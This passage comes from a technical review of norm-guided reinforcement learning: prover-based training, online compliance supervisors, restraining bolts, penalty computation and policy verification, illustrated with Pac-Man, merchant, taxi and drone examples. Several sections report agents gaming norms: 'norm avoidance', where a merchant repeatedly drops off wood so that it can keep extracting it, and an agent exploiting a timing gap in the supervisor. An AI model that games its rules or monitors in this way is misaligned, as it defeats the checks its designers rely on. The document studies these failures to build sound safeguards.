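This rule gives the norms strict priority, so no amount of ore makes up for even a slightly lower Q_N. The rule is a simple case of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which lets a designer set a level at which an objective counts as satisfied. Neufeld sets the level for Q_N at 0, the highest value it can reach, so the threshold never makes the rule less strict.

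The update for the task values, Q_x, has to assume that the agent will next take the action the two-step rule would choose. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take whichever action earns the most, but an NGRL agent may have to refuse that action. If a safe cell borders a forbidden field full of ore, the ordinary update makes the cell look valuable, and the agent walks up to the field even though it will never enter it.

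The agent can also take the action with the highest weighted sum, Q_x + wQ_N. Neufeld relies on a proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that some weight w gives the norms priority whenever at least one policy is as compliant as possible from every state.

### Why one penalty is as good as another

A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties from any state. If every non-compliant step receives the same penalty p, the size of p does not affect which policies qualify. A policy's expected total is p multiplied by its expected number of non-compliant steps, with later steps discounted, so changing the size of p multiplies every policy's total by the same positive number. For example, if one route has 0.8 such steps and another has 1.5, their totals are −0.8 and −1.5 with p = −1, and −40 and −75 with p = −50. The first route is better in both cases.

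This removes one of the two decisions that made hand-written penalties difficult, since the designer no longer has to weigh a violation against the value of ore. But it works only if the two objectives stay separate. In the weighted sum, making p 50 times as large has the same effect as making w 50 times as large, so the designer still has to find a number that is big enough. It also requires a single penalty. With one penalty for fighting and another for trespassing, the ratio between them would affect which route ranks higher.

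### NGRL and the supervisor in Pac-Man

Neufeld compared NGRL with online compliance checking (OCC) in a miniature Pac-Man game. The maze is a five-by-three grid with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gains 500 points for winning and 200 for eating the ghost when it is scared. It loses 500 points for being eaten and one for every step. The norms oblige Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person.

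Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The strict rule and the weighted sum led to the same policy, so they share a row here:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| OCC only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| NGRL only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| NGRL and OCC | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

OCC prevented every violation but made Pac-Man play much worse. The agent had learned its strategy without the norms, and when the supervisor blocked the move it ranked highest, it had to take the next best one. In a related test, Neufeld found that the next best move was sometimes to stand still, which could leave Pac-Man stuck until a ghost caught it. The NGRL agent, which had trained under the norms, won far more often.

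It also ate 142 ghosts, which is hard to reconcile with maximal compliance. The OCC agent ate none in 1,000 games, so nearly all of these violations must have been avoidable. Neufeld's proof assumes exact Q-values, which training only approximates. If a state records both characters' positions and which pellets remain, the little maze has up to 15 × 15 × 2¹¹ = 460,800 states, with up to five actions in each. At 20 steps a game, 9,000 games provide only 180,000 moves, many of them from similar opening positions. Actions the agent has never tried keep their initial Q_N of 0 and so appear compliant, which probably explains many of the 142 violations.

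Adding OCC after training caught all but one of the violations, in which Pac-Man ate a ghost because of the timing gap at the power pellet. The best agent in this test therefore still needed a check at every step.

An agent does not learn to avoid forbidden actions if the supervisor removes them during training. The agent that learned to exploit the timing gap had trained this way. When Neufeld ran it without the supervisor, it ate 478 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than three times as many as the NGRL agent, and won only 54.8 per cent of the games. It had never tried the forbidden actions, so their task values were still 0, and they ranked highest whenever the values of all the permitted actions were negative. An NGRL agent has to break the norms in training to learn to follow them. That is harmless in a simulator but could be unacceptable for a robot that trains among people.

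### A larger maze

The full-size maze has too many states for a table of Q-values. There Neufeld used linear function approximation, which estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest food and the number of ghosts one step away. Training adjusts only the weights. After 300 training games, the agents again played 1,000 test games, now with two ghosts and a norm protecting both:

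| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| OCC only | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| NGRL only | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| NGRL and OCC | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

This is the best evidence that training can replace the live prover. The NGRL agent prevented about 98 per cent of the violations without calling the prover during the test. Neufeld concludes that NGRL was more effective than OCC, presumably because the agent learned to stay out of corridors where two scared ghosts could trap it. But a difference of nine ghosts in 1,000 games could easily be chance. The drop from 43 to 21 ghosts when the agent used both methods is less likely to be chance.

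These results come from the weighted sum. Under the strict rule, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position for the whole game, where it ran no risk of eating ghosts. In a small table, many actions can have a Q_N of exactly 0, and the agent then chooses among them by task reward. With approximate values, one action nearly always has a slightly better Q_N than the rest, and under the strict rule the agent must take it regardless of task reward. The weighted sum let Pac-Man play because a large gain in reward can outweigh a tiny increase in expected penalties. The version that worked in the larger maze therefore does not give the norms strict priority.

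### Why the merchant fights

A single penalty also doesn't distinguish a bad action from a worse one. The pacifist merchant that Neufeld trained with NGRL took the right route, through the first dangerous area and around the second. But when bandits attacked in the first area, it fought them instead of unloading its goods.

The two actions have the same Q_N, as they would under a uniform hand-written penalty. Both end the attack, so the merchant leaves on the next step. With p = −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each action has a Q_N of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the agent chooses between them by task reward, which favours fighting. The contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate has no effect on the trained agent, although the prover derived it correctly every time.

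Charging −1 for each violation would bring back the difficulties of graded penalties. Neufeld instead leaves the penalty alone and uses the number of violations to break ties, a method called violation counting. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Of those, it keeps the ones that violate the fewest norms at this step.
3. Of those, it takes the one with the highest Q_x, choosing at random if several tie.

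For the attacked merchant, stage 1 keeps both fighting and unloading, and stage 2 removes fighting. The merchant unloads, and in Neufeld's test its whole path was correct. Training still needs only one prover run per transition, and the agent stores the counts in a third table next to its two sets of Q-values.

Stage 2 can act only on ties, and exact ties break easily. If random events in training left fighting at −1.899 and unloading at −1.901, stage 1 would discard unloading and the merchant would fight again. The tie held in the merchant's small game, but in a noisier world the designer would need to treat nearly equal values as equal and decide how large a difference to allow. Neufeld also notes that it isn't clear how to combine violation counting with function approximation, which produces few exact ties and already left Pac-Man motionless under the strict rule.

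### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it later

The order of the stages matters because an agent that first minimised violations at the current step could choose an action that looked harmless but led to several violations later. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas. The merchant can't avoid the first. It can then go through the second, which is the last one on that route, or go around it and pass through the other two. The trained merchant went through the second area, although it had a compliant alternative at that step, and unloaded its goods whenever bandits attacked.

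Neufeld measures this kind of foresight with the expected non-compliance count of a policy π:

ENCC(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ))].

Here compl is 1 if the action at step t violates nothing and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the non-compliant steps in a run, discounting later steps more. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Apart from the factor p, Q_N estimates the same quantity, and Neufeld proves that the three-stage rule minimises it.

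In the formula, a step that breaks five norms adds as much to the sum as a step that breaks one. The agent chooses one step with five violations over two successive steps with one violation each, because the number of violations matters only after stage 1.

Discounting can also reverse the merchant's decision. Suppose each dangerous area carries a penalty of 1 before discounting, and γ is 0.9. If the two later areas come five and eight steps after the second one, avoiding the second leads to a total penalty of 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁸ = 1.02, compared with 1 for entering it, so the merchant enters. If they come seven and ten steps after it, the total for avoiding it is only 0.83, so the merchant goes around and passes through more dangerous areas in total. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this less likely but usually slows learning. The designer no longer has to choose the size of the penalty, but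 the discount factor still determines how many later violations outweigh an immediate one.

### What the prover costs after training

Once training is over, the agent makes no more prover runs. If an agent trains for 10 million steps and each run takes 1.1 ms, the prover adds about three hours to training. Under the 2024 definition, OCC with five available actions would make the same 10 million runs in 2 million steps of operation, or about 11 hours at 50 decisions a second. After that, using the prover only in training takes less computation than OCC, and the difference grows with every further robot that uses the same policy. A filter can also replace the prover during training if its table is small enough to build.

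However, the trained agent no longer has the reasons for the verdicts. A supervisor that runs live can record the facts, norms and alternatives each time a violation occurs, without extra computation. Q_N is a single number that reflects the expected violations, and it doesn't show which norm is involved or why an exception applied. If an engineer notices a suspicious action, rerunning the prover on that state will show whether it was a violation. If it was, the engineer still won't know why the agent learned to choose it, as Neufeld points out.

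Changing a norm also takes more computation, because the agent has to be retrained. Neufeld tested this by adding an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost. In the miniature game, a retrained NGRL agent went back to eating as many ghosts as the agent with no norms. In the larger maze, the orange ghost was still protected. There, the supervisor applied the new permission to an ordinary Q-learning agent trained without it, and that agent ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The NGRL agent, after retraining, ate 18 blue ghosts and 17 orange ones, as though the permission had not been added.

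The prover's verdicts were correct during that training, but the agent's features recorded only how many ghosts were nearby, not their colours, so it couldn't learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. When Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. Someone had to notice that the new norm depended on a distinction the agent couldn't make, which might be difficult with a large set of norms. Neufeld suggests using OCC to prevent unnecessary violations while an agent retrains, which requires the computation of live checks until the new policy is ready.

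### Advisers that argue about the norms

The learner in NGRL needs only a verdict for each move, so another kind of reasoner can supply it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, replaces the DDL prover with a group of advisers. Each adviser represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the law, and builds arguments from a set of rules. Alcaraz calls the combined system π-NoCCHIO and evaluates it on a simulated taxi.

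Suppose, for example, that a norm forbids the taxi to speed. The user's adviser argues that the norm shouldn't apply because the passenger urgently needs a hospital. The law's adviser replies that an ambulance is already waiting at the next corner. The program treats the arguments as points in a graph, with an arrow from each argument to any it attacks. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, here the one about the ambulance, and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, here the one about the hospital. It repeats this until nothing changes. The ban on speeding therefore applies, and a taxi that speeds violates it.

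The system then converts the outcome into a numerical signal for the learner. AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, combined such judgements with the task reward into one number. Alcaraz now considers this unsuitable for norms, because an agent could trade obligations off against performance. π-NoCCHIO therefore uses the NGRL learner, which keeps separate values for reward and violations.

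Alcaraz writes that Jiminy, the argumentation system that π-NoCCHIO adapts, takes a lot of computation both to prepare and to run, because it needs extensive rules and has to construct the graphs of arguments. The method above takes only polynomial time to decide which arguments to accept in a finished graph, so most of the computation probably goes into building the arguments. An agent that may have less than a second to act has good reason to do this work during training. But NGRL needs a verdict at every training step, so a slow argumentation system would slow down each one.

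### Getting around a norm without violating it

Alcaraz also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the norms much as other agents exploit badly designed rewards. The agent violates no norm but behaves in a way the designer didn't intend. Alcaraz says NGRL agents are especially prone to this.

The environmentally friendly merchant, which may pick up wood only when it has none, shows how this could happen. Suppose the forest also had a depot where the merchant could drop off wood. It could then pick up one log, drop it off and be allowed to pick up another, until no wood was left. Every step would be compliant, so this merchant would have a Q_N of 0, just like one that took a single log and went on to market. The task reward would then break the tie, and it is higher for clearing the forest. A live prover wouldn't help, because it would also find every step compliant.

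Alcaraz doesn't think drafting the norms more carefully is a realistic solution, because conceptual flaws such as integer overflow and biased data have often gone unnoticed in the history of computing. The thesis instead proposes changes to the learning method and tests them in small environments that vary in three respects: whether the agent itself or something outside it causes the norm to lapse, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that would anyway take it through the state that lifts the norm.

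The second goal makes a remedy hard to design. A merchant might visit the depot only to qualify for more wood, or it might have an order to deliver there and happen to qualify afterwards. The steps could be exactly the same in both cases, so a penalty for every exception that an agent brings about itself would also punish a merchant making an honest delivery.

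## Training with automata that detect violations

Norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) has to call the prover at every training step, and its norms can't contain deadlines. A restraining bolt uses automata like those in a monitor instead of the prover. It runs one automaton for each rule alongside the agent during training, and changes the agent's reward when an automaton reaches a certain state. The name comes from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

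### The original bolt

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for satisfying a rule. The designer writes each rule as an LTLf formula and chooses its reward, and a program turns the formula into an automaton. At each training step, the automaton reads the labels and moves to its next state. Whenever the run so far satisfies the formula, the agent receives the rule's reward in addition to its task reward.

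The agent also receives the current state of every automaton. Suppose the merchant must negotiate within two steps of an attack. Its position on the map doesn't show whether it is under a deadline, so an agent that knew only its position would have to act the same way with or without one. Once the automaton's state ("Clear", "Two left" or "One left") is part of the agent's state, ordinary Q-learning can learn a different value for each. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the best policy for this enlarged problem also earns the most total reward in the original one.

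The agent doesn't need to perceive the labels. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but can't tell the guests apart. The bolt has its own sensors for each guest's identity and age, and records what each guest has received. It can therefore enforce a rule that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors, while the robot sees only the automaton's state and the rewards. The proof assumes that the hidden labels add no information about the next step beyond what the states of the agent and the automata already provide. A designer would have to check this assumption.

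De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method with unoptimised, single-threaded Python code. In the arcade game Breakout, their bolt required the agent to remove the bricks column by column from left to right. They allowed five minutes of training for an agent that could shoot at the bricks and an hour for one that could only bounce the ball. They allowed three minutes for the party robot. They chose these limits so that training always found a policy that followed the rules, though not always the best one. The times suggest that bolts are practical for small problems, but they don't show how much the automata add to training time.

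### Why rewarding compliance can fail

Many norms apply only under some condition, and an agent satisfies them automatically when the condition is absent. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A bolt that rewards compliance would reward a car at every moment when no pedestrian is around. The car could then collect more reward by continuing to drive than by reaching its destination.

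In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues showed with a small merchant map that sometimes no choice of reward can prevent this. The map has one dangerous area, a rock and a tree, and a norm forbids extracting wood. The merchant earns 50 points for each extraction and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. It also earns r points for every step at which it complies with the norm. Attempts to escape from the dangerous area always fail, and after 15 of them the episode ends with a loss of 50 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant's three main options from the dangerous area are worth:

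| What the merchant does | Task reward | Reward for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fights, then takes only the ore | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Fights, then takes ore and wood | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Keeps trying to escape | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The designer wants the merchant to take only the ore. This beats taking both resources only if r is above 103.14, and it beats staying in the dangerous area only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r works. If r is below about 74, the merchant takes the wood, and if r is higher, it stays in the dangerous area and collects rewards for leaving the tree alone. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's task.

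Penalising violations solves the problem. If the merchant loses p points for extracting wood and gets nothing for complying, taking only the ore is worth 75.4, taking both is worth 143.0 − 0.656p, and staying is worth −10.3. Any penalty above 103.14, however large, then produces the right behaviour.

### Norms as violation conditions

A normative restraining bolt (NRB), which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper, makes this change. The designer writes down the condition that violates each norm and attaches a penalty to it. Here are the three basic patterns, where `trigger` is the condition that brings the norm into force:

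- A duty to do `a` at once: F(`trigger` ∧ ¬`a`).
- A duty to do `a` before a deadline: F(`trigger` ∧ (¬`a` U `deadline`)).
- A duty to keep `a` true until a deadline: F(`trigger` ∧ (¬`deadline` U ¬`a`)).

For example, a merchant that must reach the market before sunset commits a violation if F(`at_home` ∧ (¬`at_market` U `sundown`)) holds. When trained with a 50-point penalty for this violation, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

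An automaton stays in its violated state unless it is reset. A merchant that crossed one dangerous area would therefore receive the penalty at every later step and have no reason to avoid the next area. To prevent this, Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation. They return it to its starting state for immediate duties and duties with a deadline. For a duty to keep something true, they return it to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force.

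The pacifist merchant needs two formulas:

- F(`at_danger`), with a penalty of 5.
- F(`at_danger` ∧ `attacked` ∧ ¬`unload`), with a penalty of 120.

In a dangerous cell under attack, the merchant loses 125 points for fighting and 5 for unloading. The penalties add up, so the contrary-to-duty obligation still has an effect when the merchant can't avoid violating the primary one. In the experiment, the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. After 5,000 episodes, it unloaded in the first dangerous area and went around the second. NGRL achieved this result only with violation counting.

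A bolt determines when a penalty is due, but the designer still has to choose a penalty, here 120, that outweighs the value of the goods. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found the penalty sizes by trial and error.

An exception to a prohibition is written as a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty. The environmentally friendly merchant loses 100 points for satisfying F(`at_tree` ∧ `extract`) and gains 100 for satisfying F(`at_tree` ∧ `extract` ∧ ¬`has_wood`). Its net penalty for extracting wood is therefore zero if it has none and 100 points if it already has some. After training, the merchant extracted wood once.

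The designer could merge the two into one formula that forbids extraction only when the merchant has wood. Keeping them separate lets the designer change the permission without touching the prohibition, but overlapping exceptions then need care. If another permission, also worth 100 points, allowed extraction in cold weather, a merchant with no wood on a cold day would lose 100 points for extracting and get 200 back, so the bolt would reward it for breaking the ban. In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), any number of exceptions can block the same prohibition without creating a reason to act.

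### More states to learn

Each automaton takes one table lookup per step, so running a bolt takes almost no computation. The larger cost is that the agent has more to learn. Its new state combines its old state with the state of every automaton, which gives up to

|S| × n₁ × n₂ × … × n_N

states for N norms, where |S| is the number of states in the original problem and nᵢ is the number of states in automaton i.

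Three automata with four states each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of states. In a game with 1,000 states and five actions, the agent has 5,000 Q-values to learn without a bolt and up to 320,000 with it. If it has to try each action about 100 times in each state, training grows from half a million steps to as many as 32 million. In a simulator that takes 10 microseconds per step, training time could increase from five seconds to more than five minutes. Running a 1.1 ms prover at each of the original half a million steps would take about nine minutes, so the longer training could use up much of the time saved by removing the prover.

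The real increase is often smaller. An immediate duty such as F(`at_danger`) has a two-state automaton, but because of the reset, it starts every step in the same state. The pacifist merchant's two norms therefore add no states. For the duty to negotiate within two steps, the reset eliminates the "Violated" state, leaving three states the agent can be in. Three norms of this kind multiply the number of states by at most 27, and by less if some combinations can't occur.

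Ten norms with deadlines, each with three states, still have 59,049 combinations of states, and on the same assumptions training could take almost three and a half days. A monitor avoids this growth because it only has to report violations, so it can keep the automata separate. A table of Q-values needs entries for the combinations, since the best action can depend on all the pending duties at once. If one duty requires the merchant to be at the market in three steps and another requires it to be at home in four, the merchant has to consider both before choosing a direction.

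### Computing the penalties from priorities

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced a way to calculate penalties instead of setting them by trial and error. The method, called the ordered normative restraining bolt, uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which the agent has several reward functions. It treats each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and the program finds penalties that enforce the ranking.

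The agent learns a Q-value for its task and one for the expected violations of each norm. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a),

where rᵢ is the penalty for norm i, and Qᵢ is the expected discounted number of violations of that norm, counted as a negative number. Before training, the program computes the penalties in three steps:

1. It finds all the policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. For each, it records the expected task reward and the expected violations of each norm.
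2. From these, it selects the policy with the fewest violations of the top-ranked norm. If several tie, it compares them on the next norm, and so on.
3. It finds the smallest penalties, by their sum, that make the selected policy score higher than all the others.

In an invented example of step 3 with one norm, a compliant policy earns 40 points with one unavoidable violation, and another policy earns 100 points with three violations. If r is the penalty for each violation, the compliant policy scores higher when 40 − r is greater than 100 − 3r, so r must be above 30.

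Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy matching the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed penalties matches it. If no norms conflict, a maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. These guarantees apply to optimal policies, so an agent that stops training too early may still break norms it could have obeyed. A ranking gives the top norm absolute priority over everything below it, including the agent's task.

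Step 1 takes the most computation. It may have to record many policies, at most the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, counting the automata's states too. With only 100 states and five actions, this limit is about 10⁷⁰. The actual number is usually far smaller, and the program can skip states the agent can't reach, but Neufeld and colleagues still describe the computational demands as steep.

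Neufeld and colleagues tested ordered bolts on three versions of the merchant game. In one, the merchant must reach the market before sunset and stay out of danger, but every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. When only the ban on danger was in force, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. They then ranked the sunset norm above the ban, and the program computed penalties of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for being in danger. With these penalties, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, went around the second and arrived in time. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already earns a large reward for bringing goods to market.

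Computing these two numbers took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and needed less than 256 GB of memory. At 1.1 ms per run, a prover could make about eight million checks in that time. The calculation for the pacifist merchant was much easier and produced penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that the researchers chose by hand in 2024.

### Switching norms on and off

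With separate Q-values, the agent can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero and reinstate it by restoring the original value. The program may have to repeat step 3 for the remaining norms, but not the computationally intensive step 1.

In the third merchant test, a prohibition on extracting wood was in force from the start, with a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, the permission for a merchant with no wood to extract some took effect. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it, extracted wood from the second and left the remaining trees alone.

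This only works for norms the agent has already trained with. A completely new norm needs its own automaton, and the agent has to learn new Q-values for it. The old Q-values also don't cover any states added to the automaton.

Suspending a norm can also leave the agent with Q-values that still reflect its earlier training. These values estimate the return from taking an action and then following the policy learned while the norm was in force. For instance, if a merchant has learned to avoid dangerous areas, its value for entering one is based on leaving by the shortest path, not on staying to collect ore. The agent may therefore act suboptimally after the norm is suspended until it trains again.

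### Bolts for neural networks

A table of Q-values is too large for a game like Pac-Man with many pellets. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues combined normative bolts with two common deep learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to choose actions directly.

The network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, plus one input for each state of each automaton, which is 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Three automata with four states each multiply the number of possible situations by 64 but add only 12 inputs. The network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so it doesn't have to learn the way to the nearest pellet separately for every combination of duties.

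Calculating the penalties for ordered bolts would be infeasible for this game, so Neufeld and colleagues search for them instead. Their program tries 100 sets of penalties for each set of norms. For each set of penalties, it trains five agents, has each play 1,000 games and scores the results. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core. If all 500 agents train for that long, the search takes about 2,500 core-hours, or 25 hours on 100 cores. It can take less time for an easy norm, such as the ban on eating ghosts, for which 2.5 million steps were enough.

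They also argue against strict priorities. If a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions, and leaving the garage carries any risk of one, then under a strict ranking the car never leaves. The same thing happened to Pac-Man when NGRL gave the norms strict priority in the larger maze and he never moved. The 2026 method scores each candidate by

(average score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided),

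with the sum taken over the norms and a higher rank for more important ones. With b = 10, avoiding one percentage point more of the violations of a rank-2 norm counts as much as avoiding ten points more for a rank-1 norm. The search can then accept slightly more violations of an important norm to prevent many violations of a lesser one. In one test with a larger b, compliance with the important norm improved only marginally while compliance with the lesser one became much worse.

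The hardest tests combined norms that conflict. One norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100, and another forbids eating ghosts. The deadline has the higher rank, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost and then stops. A third norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, requires Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating one. Each row below is an average over 20 agents that played 10,000 games each:

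| Norms in force | Method | Deadline missed | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| Ban | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% |
| Ban and deadline | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Ban and deadline | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
| Ban, deadline and standing still | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |

With PPO, the agents came close to the ideal and violated the duty to stand still only about three times in 1,000 games. These are good results for norms that combine a conflict, a deadline and a contrary-to-duty obligation in a game too large for tabular learning. But they depend heavily on the learning method. The DQN agents missed the deadline in two games out of five and seldom won.

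The methods also differed in how often agents used permissions. When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, DQN agents ate 1.9 per game and PPO agents 0.73, compared with about 1.8 for agents with no norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the input features make it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart, as the missing colours did for the NGRL agent in the larger maze.

In another version, the network learned from images of the game, with the automata's states as extra inputs. It learned the ban well and ate about one ghost per 1,000 games, but training failed when the norms conflicted. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives when the score reaches 100, which may be long after the agent's last good chance to eat a ghost, and the network couldn't connect the penalty to the missed chance. The software still supplied correct labels to the automata. Wrong labels would cause undeserved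 or missing penalties.

### Bolts compared with the prover

Bolts handle deadlines, which the prover-based methods can't do in general. The prover handles definitions better, because a bolt's designer has to work every counts-as norm into the formulas or labels by hand. For example, the pacifist formula contains `unload` but not `negotiate`.

Neither approach covers exceptions that nobody wrote. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, proposes an ordered bolt for such cases. The bolt treats norms as expressions of human values and permits an agent to violate a norm when the values behind it justify doing so.

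Ordered bolts have a separate value for each norm, so an engineer can see which norm a rejected action was likely to violate. In this respect, they make an agent's choices easier to explain than NGRL does. To find out why the norm applied, the engineer would still need either the formula and the history of labels or a prover's derivation.

No published experiment appears to time a bolt and a DDL prover on the same task. The 2026 paper compares only violations. It reports that under the ban, Pac-Man ate 0.02 and 0.04 ghosts per game with the normative supervisor. The bolts' averages were below 0.01, but the supervisor's tests used a simpler learner and a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid.

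The separate timings give a rough estimate of the time a bolt saves. Five hours for 20 million steps is 0.9 ms per step, so adding a 1.1 ms prover run to each step would increase one agent's training time from five hours to about eleven. A bolt would avoid the extra six hours, but they are few compared with the 2,500 core-hours that the search for penalties can take. NGRL may need a similar search, because with approximate Q-values it also depends on a well-chosen weight between norms and task. If the norms concern single moments and mention few labels, a normative filter can replace the prover with a lookup about as fast as an automaton's, so a bolt has little advantage in speed.

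The approaches differ most in how they handle a change of norms. The 2024 bolts require retraining, as NGRL does, while online compliance checking (OCC) doesn't. With ordered bolts, the agent can suspend and restore norms it knows but has to learn new ones. The deep learning version lacks this ability because Neufeld and colleagues merged the task reward and the penalties into a single reward. They did so because they knew of no standard software library for deep reinforcement learning with several objectives. After a change of norms, the agent has to train again, and the designer may also have to repeat the search for penalties.

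## Checking a trained policy by verification and by sampling

A policy trained with penalties can run without the prover, but engineers still have to check whether it complies. In the miniature Pac-Man game, the norm-guided agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games after training. If engineers have a model of the environment, they can verify the whole policy once, before deployment. Otherwise, they can check a sample of the agent's steps to estimate how often it breaks the norms.

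### Obligations that come from the reward

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses one point in any other cell. Because of strong winds, a move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in one of the other three directions. The route that earns the most reward crosses a children's playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid.

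In this wind, no policy can avoid the playground with certainty, so the obligation includes a probability:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬F `playground`)].

This means that agent α ought to see to it, through its whole strategy, that it has at least a 75 per cent chance of never entering the playground. The symbol ⊗ means "ought" and "stit" stands for "sees to it that". The formula after the colon is written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal operators such as F ("eventually").

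In Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic (EAU), an agent ought to bring about whatever its best actions guarantee, where the best actions are those with the highest expected reward. The original version covered only the agent's next action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a strategic version, in which obligations depend on what holds if the agent follows its best policy from now on.

Obligations therefore come from the reward function, whereas in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) they come from the norms. With the rewards above, the drone has no EAU obligation to avoid the playground, because its best policy is to fly over it. This use of "ought" is odd for anyone who thinks the duty exists regardless of the rewards, but it makes more sense as a design test. The designers write down the obligation they want the drone to have, and if the check fails, the reward function doesn't produce it.

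### Checking every run at once

The model checker of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas takes a Markov decision process and an obligation, and works as follows:

1. It computes the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. It deletes every transition that this policy never uses. What remains is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state and the agent has no choices left.
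3. It passes the chain to Storm, a program for probabilistic model checking, which computes whether the PCTL formula holds.

Storm doesn't need to list the possible runs. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching the playground from state s. It is 1 in the playground and 0 in any state from which the drone can't get there. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. This gives one linear equation per state, however many runs there are.

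Suppose the drone has to pass one windy corner. With probability 0.7 it gets past safely, with probability 0.1 the wind blows it into the playground, and with probability 0.2 it hits a wall and stays where it is. If x is the probability that it eventually ends up in the playground, then x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so x = 0.125. The drone avoids the playground with probability 0.875 and meets the obligation. The equation accounts for runs in which the drone hits the wall any number of times.

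For a larger test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas about the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, and they list timings for seven of them. For these seven, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an Intel i7-2620M processor. Checking whether *any* policy could guarantee the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the program had to search the full model instead of the smaller chain.

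At 1.1 ms per run, SPINdle could make about 23,000 checks in 25 seconds. An agent that makes 50 decisions a second, with one check per decision, would reach that number in under eight minutes. After that, verifying the policy once takes less computation than supervising it. The comparison is rough because the cart's formulas contain no exceptions or definitions. A designer with DDL norms could compute a normative filter, mark each violating transition in the model, and then use Storm to calculate the probability of ever taking one.

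The number of states is the main limit on verification. Miniature Pac-Man has up to 460,800 states, about nine times as many as the cart. In the full maze, each of the 97 pellets can be present or eaten, which alone gives 2⁹⁷ combinations, or about 10²⁹, and no program could store an equation for each. Engineers would have to verify a simplified model instead. The cart's model was also an approximation, which a program compiled from recorded runs.

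Step 1 can also mislead because the program computes the best policy itself, and a trained agent may have learned a worse one, as the 142 eaten ghosts show. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state that the agent meets its obligation if it actually acts optimally. To verify a trained agent, an engineer should skip step 1 and build the chain from the policy the agent learned.

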